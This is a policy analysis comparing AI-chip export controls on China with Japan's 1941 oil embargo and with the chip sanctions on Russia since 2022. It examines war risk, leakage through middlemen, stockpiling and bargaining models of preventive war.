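A rough calculation supports the longer estimates. Nagano told his colleagues in October that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour, which is 3.5 million tons or about 24 million barrels a year. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey put Japan's stocks in the spring of 1941 at about 49 million barrels. At that rate, the navy alone would have used them up in two years. Suzuki's estimate of nine or ten months is the outlier, and he may have left out oil that the armed forces held in reserve. But even the most optimistic of these men thought Japan would be unable to fight by the end of 1943.

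### The autumn conferences in Tokyo

In *Japan's Decision for War*, the US Army historian Louis Morton describes how quickly the freeze changed Japanese planning. Before the freeze, the army and navy had no agreed plan for fighting several Western powers at once, but by mid-August they had outlined one. On September 6, Japan's leaders decided to keep negotiating but to be ready for war by the end of October.

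Oil was only one reason for Japan's haste. In late 1941, Japan's navy had 70% of the American navy's tonnage. Because of American shipbuilding, Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

The prime minister, Prince Konoye, wanted to offer to withdraw some troops from China in return for a settlement. Tojo, the war minister, refused, and replaced him as prime minister in October. On November 5 the new government set an end-of-month deadline for diplomacy. Its last offer was to leave southern Indochina if the United States sold Japan oil and stopped interfering in its war with China.

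American military chiefs liked the idea of a temporary truce because it would give them time to strengthen the Philippines. Officials spent four days drafting one, but the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek protested bitterly and Churchill supported him. Hull doubted that Japan would accept the truce anyway, and Roosevelt dropped it. On November 26, Hull instead handed the Japanese ambassador a note that called for Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina.

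The ships that attacked Pearl Harbor left for Hawaii that same day, so the Hull note did not cause the decision to send them. But they had orders to turn back if diplomats reached a settlement, and after the note there was almost no chance of one. On November 30, Konoye asked why Japan could not live with broken economic relations and stay out of war. Tojo replied that the result would be "gradual impoverishment". The government approved the war unanimously the next day, and Japan attacked on December 7.

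Japan's leaders, who did not expect to conquer the United States, planned to seize Southeast Asia, fortify the islands around it, and make the war so damaging that Washington would negotiate.

### Would Japan have attacked without the embargo?

Acheson had thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, thinks the decision to attack was rational in the ordinary sense, because Japan's leaders spent months weighing "two repugnant alternatives". Record argues that American deterrence failed largely because giving up an empire and depending on Washington's goodwill looked worse to them than even a hopeless war. He adds that Roosevelt never clearly threatened war, and that the fleet Roosevelt had moved to Hawaii as a warning became a target.

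Record writes that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, but also that Washington might well have avoided it by accepting part of Japan's empire and understanding how Japan would react to sanctions. Both claims can be true if neither government was ever likely to change course.

There is good evidence that Japan was heading for war anyway. Its leaders accepted the risk of war on July 2, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, and Admiral Yamamoto had been working on the Pearl Harbor plan since January. *To Have and Have Not* (Marshall 1995) treats the whole conflict as a contest over Southeast Asia's raw materials, which Japan wanted and US leaders thought their country could not do without. The naval balance would also have turned against Japan with or without an embargo.

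On the other hand, Nagano first reacted to the oil shortage by recommending that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and make a deal with the United States. Konoye was still looking for a deal in October. Without the embargo, these men could have argued for waiting, and by winter Germany's failure to take Moscow might have made the war look much less attractive. Bruce Russett, another political scientist whom Record quotes, concludes that Japan would not have attacked if it had not lost its supplies.

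Without the embargo, Japan probably would not have attacked the United States in December 1941, though a later war over Southeast Asia would still have been quite possible. But a compromise to keep the peace would have helped Japan continue its brutal occupation of China, as The National Interest's *How Imperial Japan’s War on China Led to War with America* points out.

### Why expected trade may matter more than current trade

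Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has a general theory that fits this case well. Liberals usually expect trade to keep the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power, worry that trade makes countries vulnerable. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue.

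In a simple version of his argument, the expected value of trade is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that trade continues, *B* is its benefit, and *C* is the harm from losing it after the economy has come to depend on it. Suppose *B* is 10 and *C* is 20. If leaders think there is a 90% chance that trade will continue, its expected value is 7, and they have a strong reason to keep the peace. At 50%, the expected value is −5, even though the current level of trade may be the same.

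In the Bloomberg podcast interview *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland applies this to Japan. Japan cooperated with the United States in the 1920s, while trade was growing. Then the American tariffs of 1930 helped destroy two-thirds of Japan's trade within a year and a half, and Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. He estimates that by 1941 the oil restrictions were making Japan decline by about 20% a year.

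Copeland claims that at least 75% of the big conflicts between great powers in the past 250 years were directly connected to trade. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that Copeland studies only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. This leaves out long peaceful relationships, so the method may understate how often trade prevents war. Fordham also thinks Copeland pays too little attention to domestic politics. Assassinations and other pressures had removed many moderates from Japanese public life by 1941, and a different group of leaders might have accepted a deal.

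Another criticism, from Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*, is that theories like Copeland's don't explain where expectations about trade come from. This makes the theory harder to apply to China. Beijing's expectations may depend on new export rules, but also on American elections, the progress of Chinese fabs, or what Trump tells Xi in private.

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the threat of blockade and international sanctions encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to seek self-sufficiency, especially after the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935. They pursued it partly by conquering territory with resources they lacked, which brought more sanctions. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned in 1935 that Japan would carve out an empire by force if it did not get "economic elbow-room",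 according to Foreign Policy's *The Great Decoupling*.

Like Japan, China has responded by seeking self-sufficiency, but it has done so mostly by building chip fabs at home. Japan could not do the equivalent because it had very little domestic oil. Mulder's argument therefore helps explain why controls speed up Huawei's work, but it is less useful for judging whether China would go to war.

### Who compares chips with oil

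In June 2020, after Washington moved to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison asked in The National Interest whether the cutoff could become a modern version of the oil embargo. He worried that leaders may choose a very risky war over slow strangulation. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, used the same precedent in 2023 to warn that cutting off essential chips could help turn an economic conflict into a military one.

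In August 2022, Copeland (2022) made the most detailed comparison with the 1941 embargo, in *When Trade Leads to War*. He wrote that China got more than 90% of its high-tech chips from Taiwan and needed them to catch up with the United States. He thought that if Chinese officials suspected Washington was about to cut off those chips, they might decide to take the island before their economy declined. He also mentioned a prominent Chinese economist who had called for taking Taiwan if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

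The United States restricted China's access to the best AI chips two months later, and China did not attack. This counts against the strongest form of the warning, although leaks reduced the effect of the restrictions and Taiwan still sells China large numbers of ordinary chips. By July 2025 Copeland himself considered an attack on Taiwan very unlikely, because China would lose so much trade.

In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) asks whether the United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking machines and design tools so that China continues to rely on imported chips. He hopes this reliance would help deter Beijing. Copeland similarly advises assuring China that Taiwanese chips will keep coming, even if it can't buy the most sophisticated Dutch machines. A coalition enforcing a pause could not follow this advice in full, because it would have to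 withhold AI chips as well.

Friar Musings' *The Start of the Asia-Pacific War* distinguishes an embargo from a blockade, which offers a reason not to blame embargoes for the wars that follow them. A country that refuses to sell its own oil is choosing what to do with its own goods, while a navy that stops other countries' tankers is using force. This distinction is a good answer to the claim that the United States started the Pacific War. It is less helpful for predicting what a government will do, because Japan was running out of fuel at the same rate whether the cutoff was called an embargo or a blockade.

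### How oil and chips differ

| | Oil for Japan in 1941 | AI chips for China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After supplies stop | Stocks run out within about two years | Chips already in China keep working for years |
| Military effect | Ships and planes stop | AI progress slows, but ships and planes keep moving |
| Production at home | About 10% of needs | Growing, but well behind in quality and quantity |
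| Trade lost | Half to three-quarters of all foreign trade | A small part of foreign trade |
| American demand | Leave China and Indochina | None at present |
| War already under way | Yes, for four years | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Neither side | Both sides |

The most important difference is probably that chips last, while oil is used up. Without new oil, Japan's navy could fight only until its reserves ran out. China could still train models on the chips it had if it got no new ones, and would fall further behind only because its rivals kept adding more. Suppose that China starts with one-sixth of American computing power, and that American computing power doubles every year while China's stays the same. After two years, the gap would have grown from 6-fold to 24-fold.

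That decline looks more like Japan's problem with the naval balance than its oil problem. It could still frighten leaders who thought AI would decide the next war, but it gives them no obvious deadline for acting. A coalition that paused its own companies would also slow the decline. Roosevelt could not slow Japan's naval decline in the same way while he was building a fleet to fight Germany.

Rented computing power is more like oil, because a customer loses it as soon as the contract ends. Strict enforcement of the November rule could therefore hit Chinese companies suddenly. But even in Rhodium's stricter scenario, they would keep about half of the computing power they would otherwise have in 2027, whereas Japan had almost no other oil.

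AI chips matter less to China's present military strength than oil did to Japan's in 1941. Most weapons use older chips, many of which China can make. The closest modern equivalent of the 1941 embargo would be an oil embargo, since China imports around 70% of its crude.

A country can benefit from waiting if it can replace what it has lost. Japan tried to make synthetic fuel but never produced nearly enough. China's fabs could narrow the gap considerably by 2030 if they expand as fast as Rhodium thinks possible. A leader who expected that would have a good reason to do what Konoye suggested and endure the damage without fighting.

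The oil fields of the Dutch East Indies were also worth capturing. The Dutch wrecked many of the installations before they surrendered, but Japanese engineers restored output to about three-quarters of its prewar level by 1943. A captured chip fab would be much harder to restart, because it depends on foreign machines, parts and specialists.

The embargo came with a demand that Japan withdraw from China, which made it harder for Japan to back down. Withdrawing would have meant admitting that 180,000 soldiers had died for nothing, and Japanese leaders suspected that Washington would ask for Manchuria and Korea next. Signing a cap on AI training would be a much smaller concession, especially if the United States signed too. The current chip controls are worse in one respect, because Japan knew what the United States wanted, but the United States has not made clear what it wants now.

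Nuclear weapons make a deliberate war between China and the United States far more dangerous than the one Japan chose, but they don't rule out a limited war and might even make one look more manageable. Japan wrongly bet that the United States would settle for less than total victory. China's leaders could be more confident that no American army would march on Beijing, so they might think they could fight over Taiwan and then negotiate.

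### Which parts of the comparison carry over

Most of the differences make war less likely than it was in 1941. The danger would rise if a coalition denied China ordinary chips, oil and dollars as well as AI chips, because this would cause broad economic damage, as the asset freeze did to Japan. It would also rise if Chinese leaders became convinced that a few years of falling behind in AI would leave them defenseless, because they would then face a deadline even if they weren't running out of oil, as Japan was.

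How the freeze grew is the most useful warning for people who write export controls. Roosevelt wanted a measure he could tighten and loosen, but officials who disagreed turned it into a full embargo by not approving payments. The case-by-case reviews under the November rule could likewise produce a much harsher policy than Washington announced if officials approved no applications. Private companies can have the same effect by stopping sales that the rule would still allow with a license, as Nvidia reportedly did in Southeast Asia.

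Miller's finding also applies directly to chip denial. Before tightening restrictions, a coalition could estimate how much computing power China would lose in the first year and how much of its wider trade would suffer. It could also decide in advance which official has the authority to restore supplies. Roosevelt had that authority in August 1941, but by the time he learned he needed to use it, restoring the oil would have looked like a retreat.

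## Russia after 2022: cutting off a hostile nuclear power

Russia is a closer match for China than Japan was in 1941, because it has nuclear weapons and a coalition has tried since February 2022 to keep chips, among other goods, from reaching it. Russia answered the sanctions mainly with economic measures, and its most dangerous actions against coalition members seem to have been responses to weapons supplies for Ukraine. The comparison is limited, though, because the controls leaked, mostly through China, and Russia had no advanced fab nearby to capture.

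### The controls of February 2022

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS announced that exporters would need licenses to send Russia chips, computers, telecommunications equipment, sensors and other advanced goods, and that it would refuse most applications. The foreign direct product rule extended the license requirement to many goods made abroad. The United States exempted countries that adopted similar controls, which gave companies in those countries a reason to support the controls. TSMC soon stopped supplying Russia. This hurt because Russia's own fabs were well over a decade behind, and its best-known processor designers, Baikal Electronics and MCST, relied on TSMC to make their chips.

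Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly series from the Kyiv School of Economics' institute, count 12 members of the coalition: the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Switzerland, Norway, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The coalition includes every country that leads in making advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

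Investigators in Ukraine took captured weapons apart to see what Russia needed. *Silicon Lifeline*, a report by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), traced the electronics to the United States, Japan, Taiwan and several European countries, among others. RUSI examined 27 weapons and found at least 450 foreign components, according to Shephard Media's *Russian weapons riddled with Western electronic components, RUSI finds*. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan now share a list of 50 "common high priority" product types in six tiers. The top tier is integrated circuits, because Russia's precision weapons need them and Russia barely makes any.

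The EU said its sanctions were meant to weaken Russia's economic base, deprive it of critical technologies and limit its ability to wage war. These aims are close to economic warfare, although the coalition also tied the measures to one act, the invasion.

### How much Russia lost

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs records through December 2023 to estimate the effect of all the coalition's export bans, which covered 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value. Coalition members banned different products at different times, so the researchers could compare banned imports with those still legal. For example, if the EU banned a part that Japan still allowed, they could measure how far German sales of it to Russia fell relative to Japanese sales.

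Russia's imports of banned products from the countries that banned their sale fell by 55% relative to other imports. Countries friendlier to Russia, such as China and Turkey, sold it nearly 150% more of the same products. Nearly all of this increase was goods they resold rather than made, and about two-thirds of it came originally from countries that had banned the sales. Russia's total imports of the banned products still fell by 27%, so middlemen made up for about half of the loss. Russian firms that had depended on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

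Risinger and Hilgenstock look only at the 50 high-priority products, with data into 2025. They find that the value of Russia's imports of these products fell by more than half for an extended period and has not recovered to prewar levels, even though Russia's arms factories needed more of them. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. These figures come from Russia's trading partners because Russia stopped publishing its own. They miss some trade, so the true fall in value may be smaller. But because Russia was paying higher prices, the number of items it received probably fell further than their value did.

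Some researchers think Russia replaced far more of its lost imports. In *Working Around Sanctions*, a paper for the French research center CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) find that by 2023 countries outside the coalition had fully made up for the losses in 73% of high-priority product categories. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise reported that Russia's supplies of transistors and microprocessors had returned to prewar levels.

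The estimates differ partly because they weight goods differently. Emlinger and Lefebvre give every product category the same weight, so roller bearings count as much as processors, while the Kyiv researchers add up dollar values. But Emlinger and Lefebvre also find that Russia's imports of sanctioned goods rose overall, which is hard to reconcile with a 27% fall. The Kyiv data are more recent, and Egorov and colleagues' method better separates the effect of the bans from wartime demand. Russia probably suffered a large but partial loss.

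The loss seems to have been especially large for chips. An earlier edition of the Kyiv tracker, by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), shows that Russia bought most of its top-tier chips from the Netherlands before the war, at around $20 million a month. These purchases jumped to $63 million in December 2021, apparently because Russia was stockpiling for the invasion. After the invasion, Hong Kong became the largest source, but its sales were barely enough to replace the Dutch shipments alone.

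### Routes and prices

Chinese factories could replace many ordinary parts, but the trade in processors moved to Hong Kong, which suggests that Western chips were passing through the city. Byrne's *In Plain Sight* describes how Compel, a large Russian distributor, kept importing Western microelectronics through Germany and Hong Kong after the invasion.

Turkey and the countries around Russia sold it much more than before, but from a low base. Between 2021 and 2023, Russia's imports of sanctioned products rose by 224% from Turkey and by 1,012% from Armenia, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre. The Bank of Finland paper *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola 2023) found similarly rapid growth across Central Asia and the Caucasus but called the region's share of Russian imports moderate. The United Arab Emirates publishes no detailed trade data, but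 an earlier Kyiv investigation put its share of high-priority goods at about 5% in 2023.

The coalition could close a route quickly when it threatened the banks involved. India's monthly sales to Russia of one tier of goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, rose from no more than $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and by September monthly sales had fallen to $7 million.

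Russia also paid more for what it got. By 2025 it was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods, although for most of the war it paid less than 50% above world prices. These figures are compatible if China charges its other customers less than the world price. For example, if those customers pay $1 for a part, the world average is $3, and Russia pays $4, then Russia pays four times what they do but only 33% more than the world average.

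Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, a study from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, also found that the price Russia paid China for sanctioned goods rose steeply, by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for a comparison group. Press accounts disagree about that group. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, says it was Russia's other suppliers, while The Moscow Times (2025) says it was China's other customers. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia, for example, rose by 76% in value but fell by 13% in quantity, so each bearing cost about twice as much.

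Higher prices alone could not have stopped Russia from making missiles. Before the war, it bought roughly $240 million of top-tier chips a year from the Netherlands, so paying four times as much would have added about $700 million to a military budget of well over $100 billion. Most weapons also use fairly ordinary chips. According to *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026), Ukraine found Japanese parts in about 90% of the cruise missiles and drones used in attacks. Most of these parts were civilian components that had come through other countries.

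The chips for a large AI cluster would cost more than a suitcase of microcontrollers and be harder to hide. At about $50,000 each, 50,000 Nvidia H200s cost $2.5 billion. At four times that price, they would cost $10 billion.

### Russia's access to AI chips

Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle summarized in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Новости Украины Сегодня's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* adds that more than 300 companies supplied them, including some in the Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Ukrainian intelligence found Nvidia parts in drones and in a missile, so at least some of the purchases weren't for data centers.

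Neither account gives a separate figure for AI chips. If Russia had spent the whole €100 million on AI servers at around $400,000 each, it would have about 2,300 chips. If those were all H200s, training a 500-billion-parameter model on them would take about two years, compared with five weeks on 50,000 H200s. By Nanos and colleagues' estimate, China has more than 300 times that many restricted chips.

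Russia may have other supplies that customs records miss. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that advertise restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of the companies says it gets the chips from Malaysia. These advertisements don't confirm that any chips were delivered. Russia's data centers are also short of memory and storage. In October 2026 the government was considering whether to again allow imports of Samsung and SK Hynix products without the makers' consent, according to Chen (2026) in *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products*. The controls have probably kept Russia from building anything close to a frontier cluster, although it might not have built one without them.

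### Did Russia escalate because of the controls?

The chip controls, the financial sanctions and the first big promises of arms for Ukraine all came within about a week, so timing alone can't show which of them Russia was reacting to. Moscow's stated reasons and its choice of targets help to distinguish them.

| Russian action | Apparent cause | Link to chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces put on alert, February 2022 | Sanctions and hostile statements by NATO leaders | Possible, but Putin didn't mention chips |
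| Ban on exporting over 200 products, March 2022 | Sanctions in general | Indirect |
| Gas cut-offs to Europe, April–September 2022 | Sanctions, especially financial ones | Weak |
| Limits on exports of neon and similar gases, mid-2022 | Sanctions, including those on technology | Strong |
| Seizure of Western companies' Russian businesses, 2023 | Western action against Russian assets | None apparent |
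| Sabotage in Europe, mostly from 2023 | Mainly support for Ukraine | None apparent |
| New nuclear doctrine and missile launch, November 2024 | Ukraine firing Western missiles into Russia | None |

The nuclear alert is the most worrying part of this episode for anyone planning chip denial. When Putin ordered it on February 27, he complained about "illegal" sanctions as well as NATO leaders' statements. The day before, Western governments had announced that they would block Russia's central bank from using its reserves, a much bigger immediate shock than losing chips. A week later Putin said the sanctions were like a declaration of war, but thanked God that it had not come to that. A nuclear power can evidently regard sanctions as close to war without attacking the countries that impose them.

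Russia's closest response in kind to the chip controls was to limit exports of neon, which chipmakers use in the lasers that print circuits. A Russian deputy industry minister suggested that the limits might strengthen the country's negotiating position. But chipmakers had stocks and found other suppliers, and the controls stayed in place. Russia did far more damage to Europe by cutting off natural gas, but Europe kept its sanctions too.

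Russia mostly took foreign companies' assets in response to threats against its own. In April 2023, it seized control of the Russian businesses of two energy companies, Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. That July, it seized control of the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg.

Sabotage is harder to explain. Many of the targets had some connection to Ukraine's war effort. In March 2024, men working for Russia burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, and in November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line that carries aid there. If Moscow had wanted revenge for the chip controls, it could have attacked ASML or a big chip distributor. The best-known Russian operation involving ASML was the theft of chipmaking information, and a Dutch court sentenced a former employee to three years in prison in 2025 for passing it to Russia.

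Some attacks don't fit this pattern. Poland blamed Russian intelligence for a May 2024 fire that destroyed a Warsaw shopping center with no obvious connection to arms. Moscow may have wanted to make European voters tired of confronting Russia at all, in which case it was fighting sanctions as well as arms supplies. The worst year for sabotage also began just after Washington threatened foreign banks with sanctions for financing Russian arms production.

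September 2024 is a slightly cleaner comparison. Russia had just lost most of its new supply from India. Putin threatened NATO that month, but over letting Ukraine fire long-range Western missiles into Russia, which he said would put NATO countries at war with Russia. On this evidence, the chip controls probably caused some economic retaliation and a good deal of smuggling, but little or no violence.

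### Using Russia to predict China

The Russian case is encouraging for supporters of chip denial. A coalition openly tried to weaken a nuclear power during a war, and Russia did not attack it over the chips. Russia had more reason to be desperate than China does, since it was losing access to parts for weapons it used every day and could make few of those parts itself. Russia's chip industry is still fragile enough that a RUSI paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) recommends cutting off the materials and modernization it depends on.

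Russia could get by without escalating, which weakens this inference. It paid China's prices and kept making missiles. It was also already fighting a large war, so attacking a coalition member over chips would have meant going to war with NATO as well. China's military is not committed to a war, and China has more ways left to hurt the coalition.

Opponents of chip denial can point out that the controls did not end the war or stop Russia from making advanced weapons, and that they made Russia more dependent on China. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, call China the decisive outside enabler of Russia's war and note warnings from European officials that Russian and Chinese hybrid campaigns (sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation) are converging. If a coalition cut off China, the two countries might work together more closely.

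But the leakage to Russia is a poor guide to how much would reach China if the coalition seriously tried to deny it chips. Russia's neighbor China had its own electronics industry and no intention of enforcing the rules. No country outside the coalition could supply China in the same way, because none makes chips as good as Nvidia's. China would have to rely on its own fabs and on smugglers, whom Washington has only recently tried hard to stop.

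The coalition would also lose more sales by cutting off China. Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of high-priority goods before the war, according to Risinger and colleagues, while China buys a very large share. Governments that easily gave up Russian customers might seek exemptions to keep selling to Chinese ones.

Even without these differences, one case would be weak evidence. If someone had no idea how often a nuclear power would fight over chips, and thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, their initial estimate would be 50%. One peaceful case would lower it only to 33%.

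The Russian case is least useful for understanding the risk over Taiwan. Ukraine had no advanced fabs, so Russia could not have solved its chip shortage by winning the war. Its decision not to fight for chips is therefore almost no evidence of what China would do, since China already claims Taiwan, where most of the world's best fabs are.

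## Timing, stockpiling and the incentive to act before it is too late

A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years has a reason to fight while it is still strong. The risk of war therefore depends on how quickly a coalition denies chips, as well as how many it denies. Gradual denial gives China less reason to fight early, but it also gives Chinese companies time to stockpile.

### Why a stronger rival's promises are hard to believe

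War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes can't. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, and the declining state would like to accept, but nobody can enforce the promise, and the rising state will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

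Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia could push Austria harder there without a war. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when such bargains fail. Two states that avoid war keep what it would have destroyed, and the rising state can offer this surplus to the declining one in exchange for peace. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the surplus in a single period. A large shift is less dangerous if it happens slowly, because the declining state keeps some bargaining power during the shift.

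### A worked example

Suppose an excluded state and a coalition dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The excluded state would win a war now with probability 0.7 and a war later with probability *p*. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and war reduces the excluded state's payoff by 0.2. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of who would win a real war.

Fighting now yields 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2. If the excluded state waits, the coalition can give it at most the whole prize now, worth 1. In the second period, the coalition will offer only *p* − 0.2, just enough to prevent a war. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 + *p* − 0.2, so the excluded state fights early only if *p* is below 0.4.

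The coalition can make up for a fall in *p* with concessions today. To keep the peace, it would have to concede 0.7 of the prize now if *p* stayed at 0.7, and 0.9 if it fell to 0.5. If *p* fell below 0.4, even conceding the whole prize would not be enough.

If the losses from war are 0.4 or more, fighting early is never better than waiting for the whole prize, because fighting yields at most 1 and waiting yields at least 1. The losses from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed the value of the whole prize unless the war stayed limited.

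A third period shows why speed matters. Fighting at once now yields 3 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.9.

| Schedule | Chance of winning in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden denial | 0.7, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.5 | Fights at once |
| Gradual denial | 0.7, 0.6, 0.35 | 2.0 | Does not fight |
| Sudden denial with a stockpile | 0.7, 0.7, 0.35 | 2.2 | Fights in period 2 |
| Sudden denial with a stockpile and better chips of its own | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 2.2 | Does not fight |

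Under gradual denial, the excluded state is still fairly strong in the second period. A war then would be worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 to it, so the coalition has to offer terms at least that good. This prevents an immediate war only if the decline is quite slow. If the excluded state's chance of winning fell to 0.5 in the second period instead of 0.6, it would fight at once.

A stockpile by itself only delays the original two-period choice. When the stockpile runs out, the excluded state faces that choice with *p* at 0.35, and it avoids war only if it has used the extra time to replace what it lost.

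The example also suggests that leaders might accept a costlier war the longer they expect to keep the prize. With three periods and sudden denial, a war would have to cost 1.1 to rule out fighting, compared with 0.4 in the two-period version.

Chip denial has little effect on the weapons China has now, so any fall in *p* depends on what its leaders expect from AI later. A coalition can also limit the fall by restraining itself. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and a coalition that capped its own training runs would be giving up strength in this way.

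### What Chinese companies bought before each round of controls

Chinese companies have repeatedly stocked up when they expected new restrictions. Many of their purchases were deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which are older and less precise than ASML's best.

- **Early 2023:** Chipmakers scramble for machines, spare parts and materials before the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agree on tighter controls, according to Pan, in *Tech war*.
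- **October 2023:** The United States tightens its controls. China imports $4.3 billion of chipmaking machines that month, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, as reported by Cao, in *China sees surge in value of semiconductor manufacturing equipment orders*.
- **December 2023:** Imports of Dutch lithography machines rise almost 1,000% from a year earlier, to $1.1 billion. Dutch restrictions begin in January, according to the Taipei Times (2024).
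- **January to July 2024:** Machine imports reach a record $25.9 billion, compared with $18 billion in the same months of 2023, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*.
- **First half of 2024:** Huawei, Baidu and others stockpile high-bandwidth memory from Samsung. A source quoted in Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024) says China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory. Washington restricts it in December.
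- **Early 2025:** ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ask Nvidia for about a million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible. Washington requires licenses in April, before Nvidia has delivered them all, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*.

China's imports of chipmaking machines rose 14% to nearly $40 billion in 2023, while its total imports fell 5.5%, according to Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*. In the first half of 2024, Chinese purchases reached a record just as chipmakers worldwide cut their investment. Fear of export controls probably explains a good part of the difference, although some of the machines would have gone to China anyway because its chipmakers were building new fabs.

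The size of the H20 stockpile is less certain. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported at least $16 billion of orders in the first quarter of 2025. KrASIA's sources put the rush orders at more than $12 billion and said Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth. Yet Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* cites a Chinese report that ByteDance alone had stockpiled about $13.7 billion of chips. That total may include earlier purchases or orders that Nvidia never filled. ByteDance later sold some of its chips to Tencent and Alibaba, which looks more like a company managing its supplies than a government preparing for war.

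Stockpiling has continued since. China's two largest memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) cites a think tank's estimate that China may have received up to 90 such machines a year. The rush has slowed, with China's share of ASML's revenue falling from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

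Gaps in the controls made stockpiling easier. The House of Representatives' committee on China found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that Chinese companies were aggressively buying advanced DUV machines that governments had barred only particular buyers from purchasing. The Netherlands revoked export licenses for two newer models in September 2024, but ASML had already shipped many of them, according to Fudzilla.

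### How long the stocks would last

Stocks of memory, AI chips and machines last for different lengths of time. Huawei's memory stockpile is somewhat like Japan's oil, because every AI chip the company builds uses some of it up. But AI chips wear out slowly. American cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and some still rent out Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

Heavy use destroys some chips. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days caused by faults in the processors or their memory. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year at that rate, and 62% would still work after five years. The true loss was probably smaller, since engineers can get some faulty chips working again. Older chips also use more electricity than newer ones for the same work, but China has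 plenty of electricity.

A chip can become uncompetitive long before it breaks. The million H20s that Chinese companies wanted would have covered about one year of planned purchases. After that, the companies' computing power would have stopped growing, although better algorithms would have made up for some of the loss. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years a fixed set of chips could train a model that would need nine times as many chips today. American companies would benefit from better algorithms too.

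Chipmaking machines give China the most time because they keep producing new chips for many years, but they need spare parts and repairs. ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on its machines in China but can upgrade them only to a limited extent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. A coalition that also banned maintenance could shorten the life of China's existing machines.

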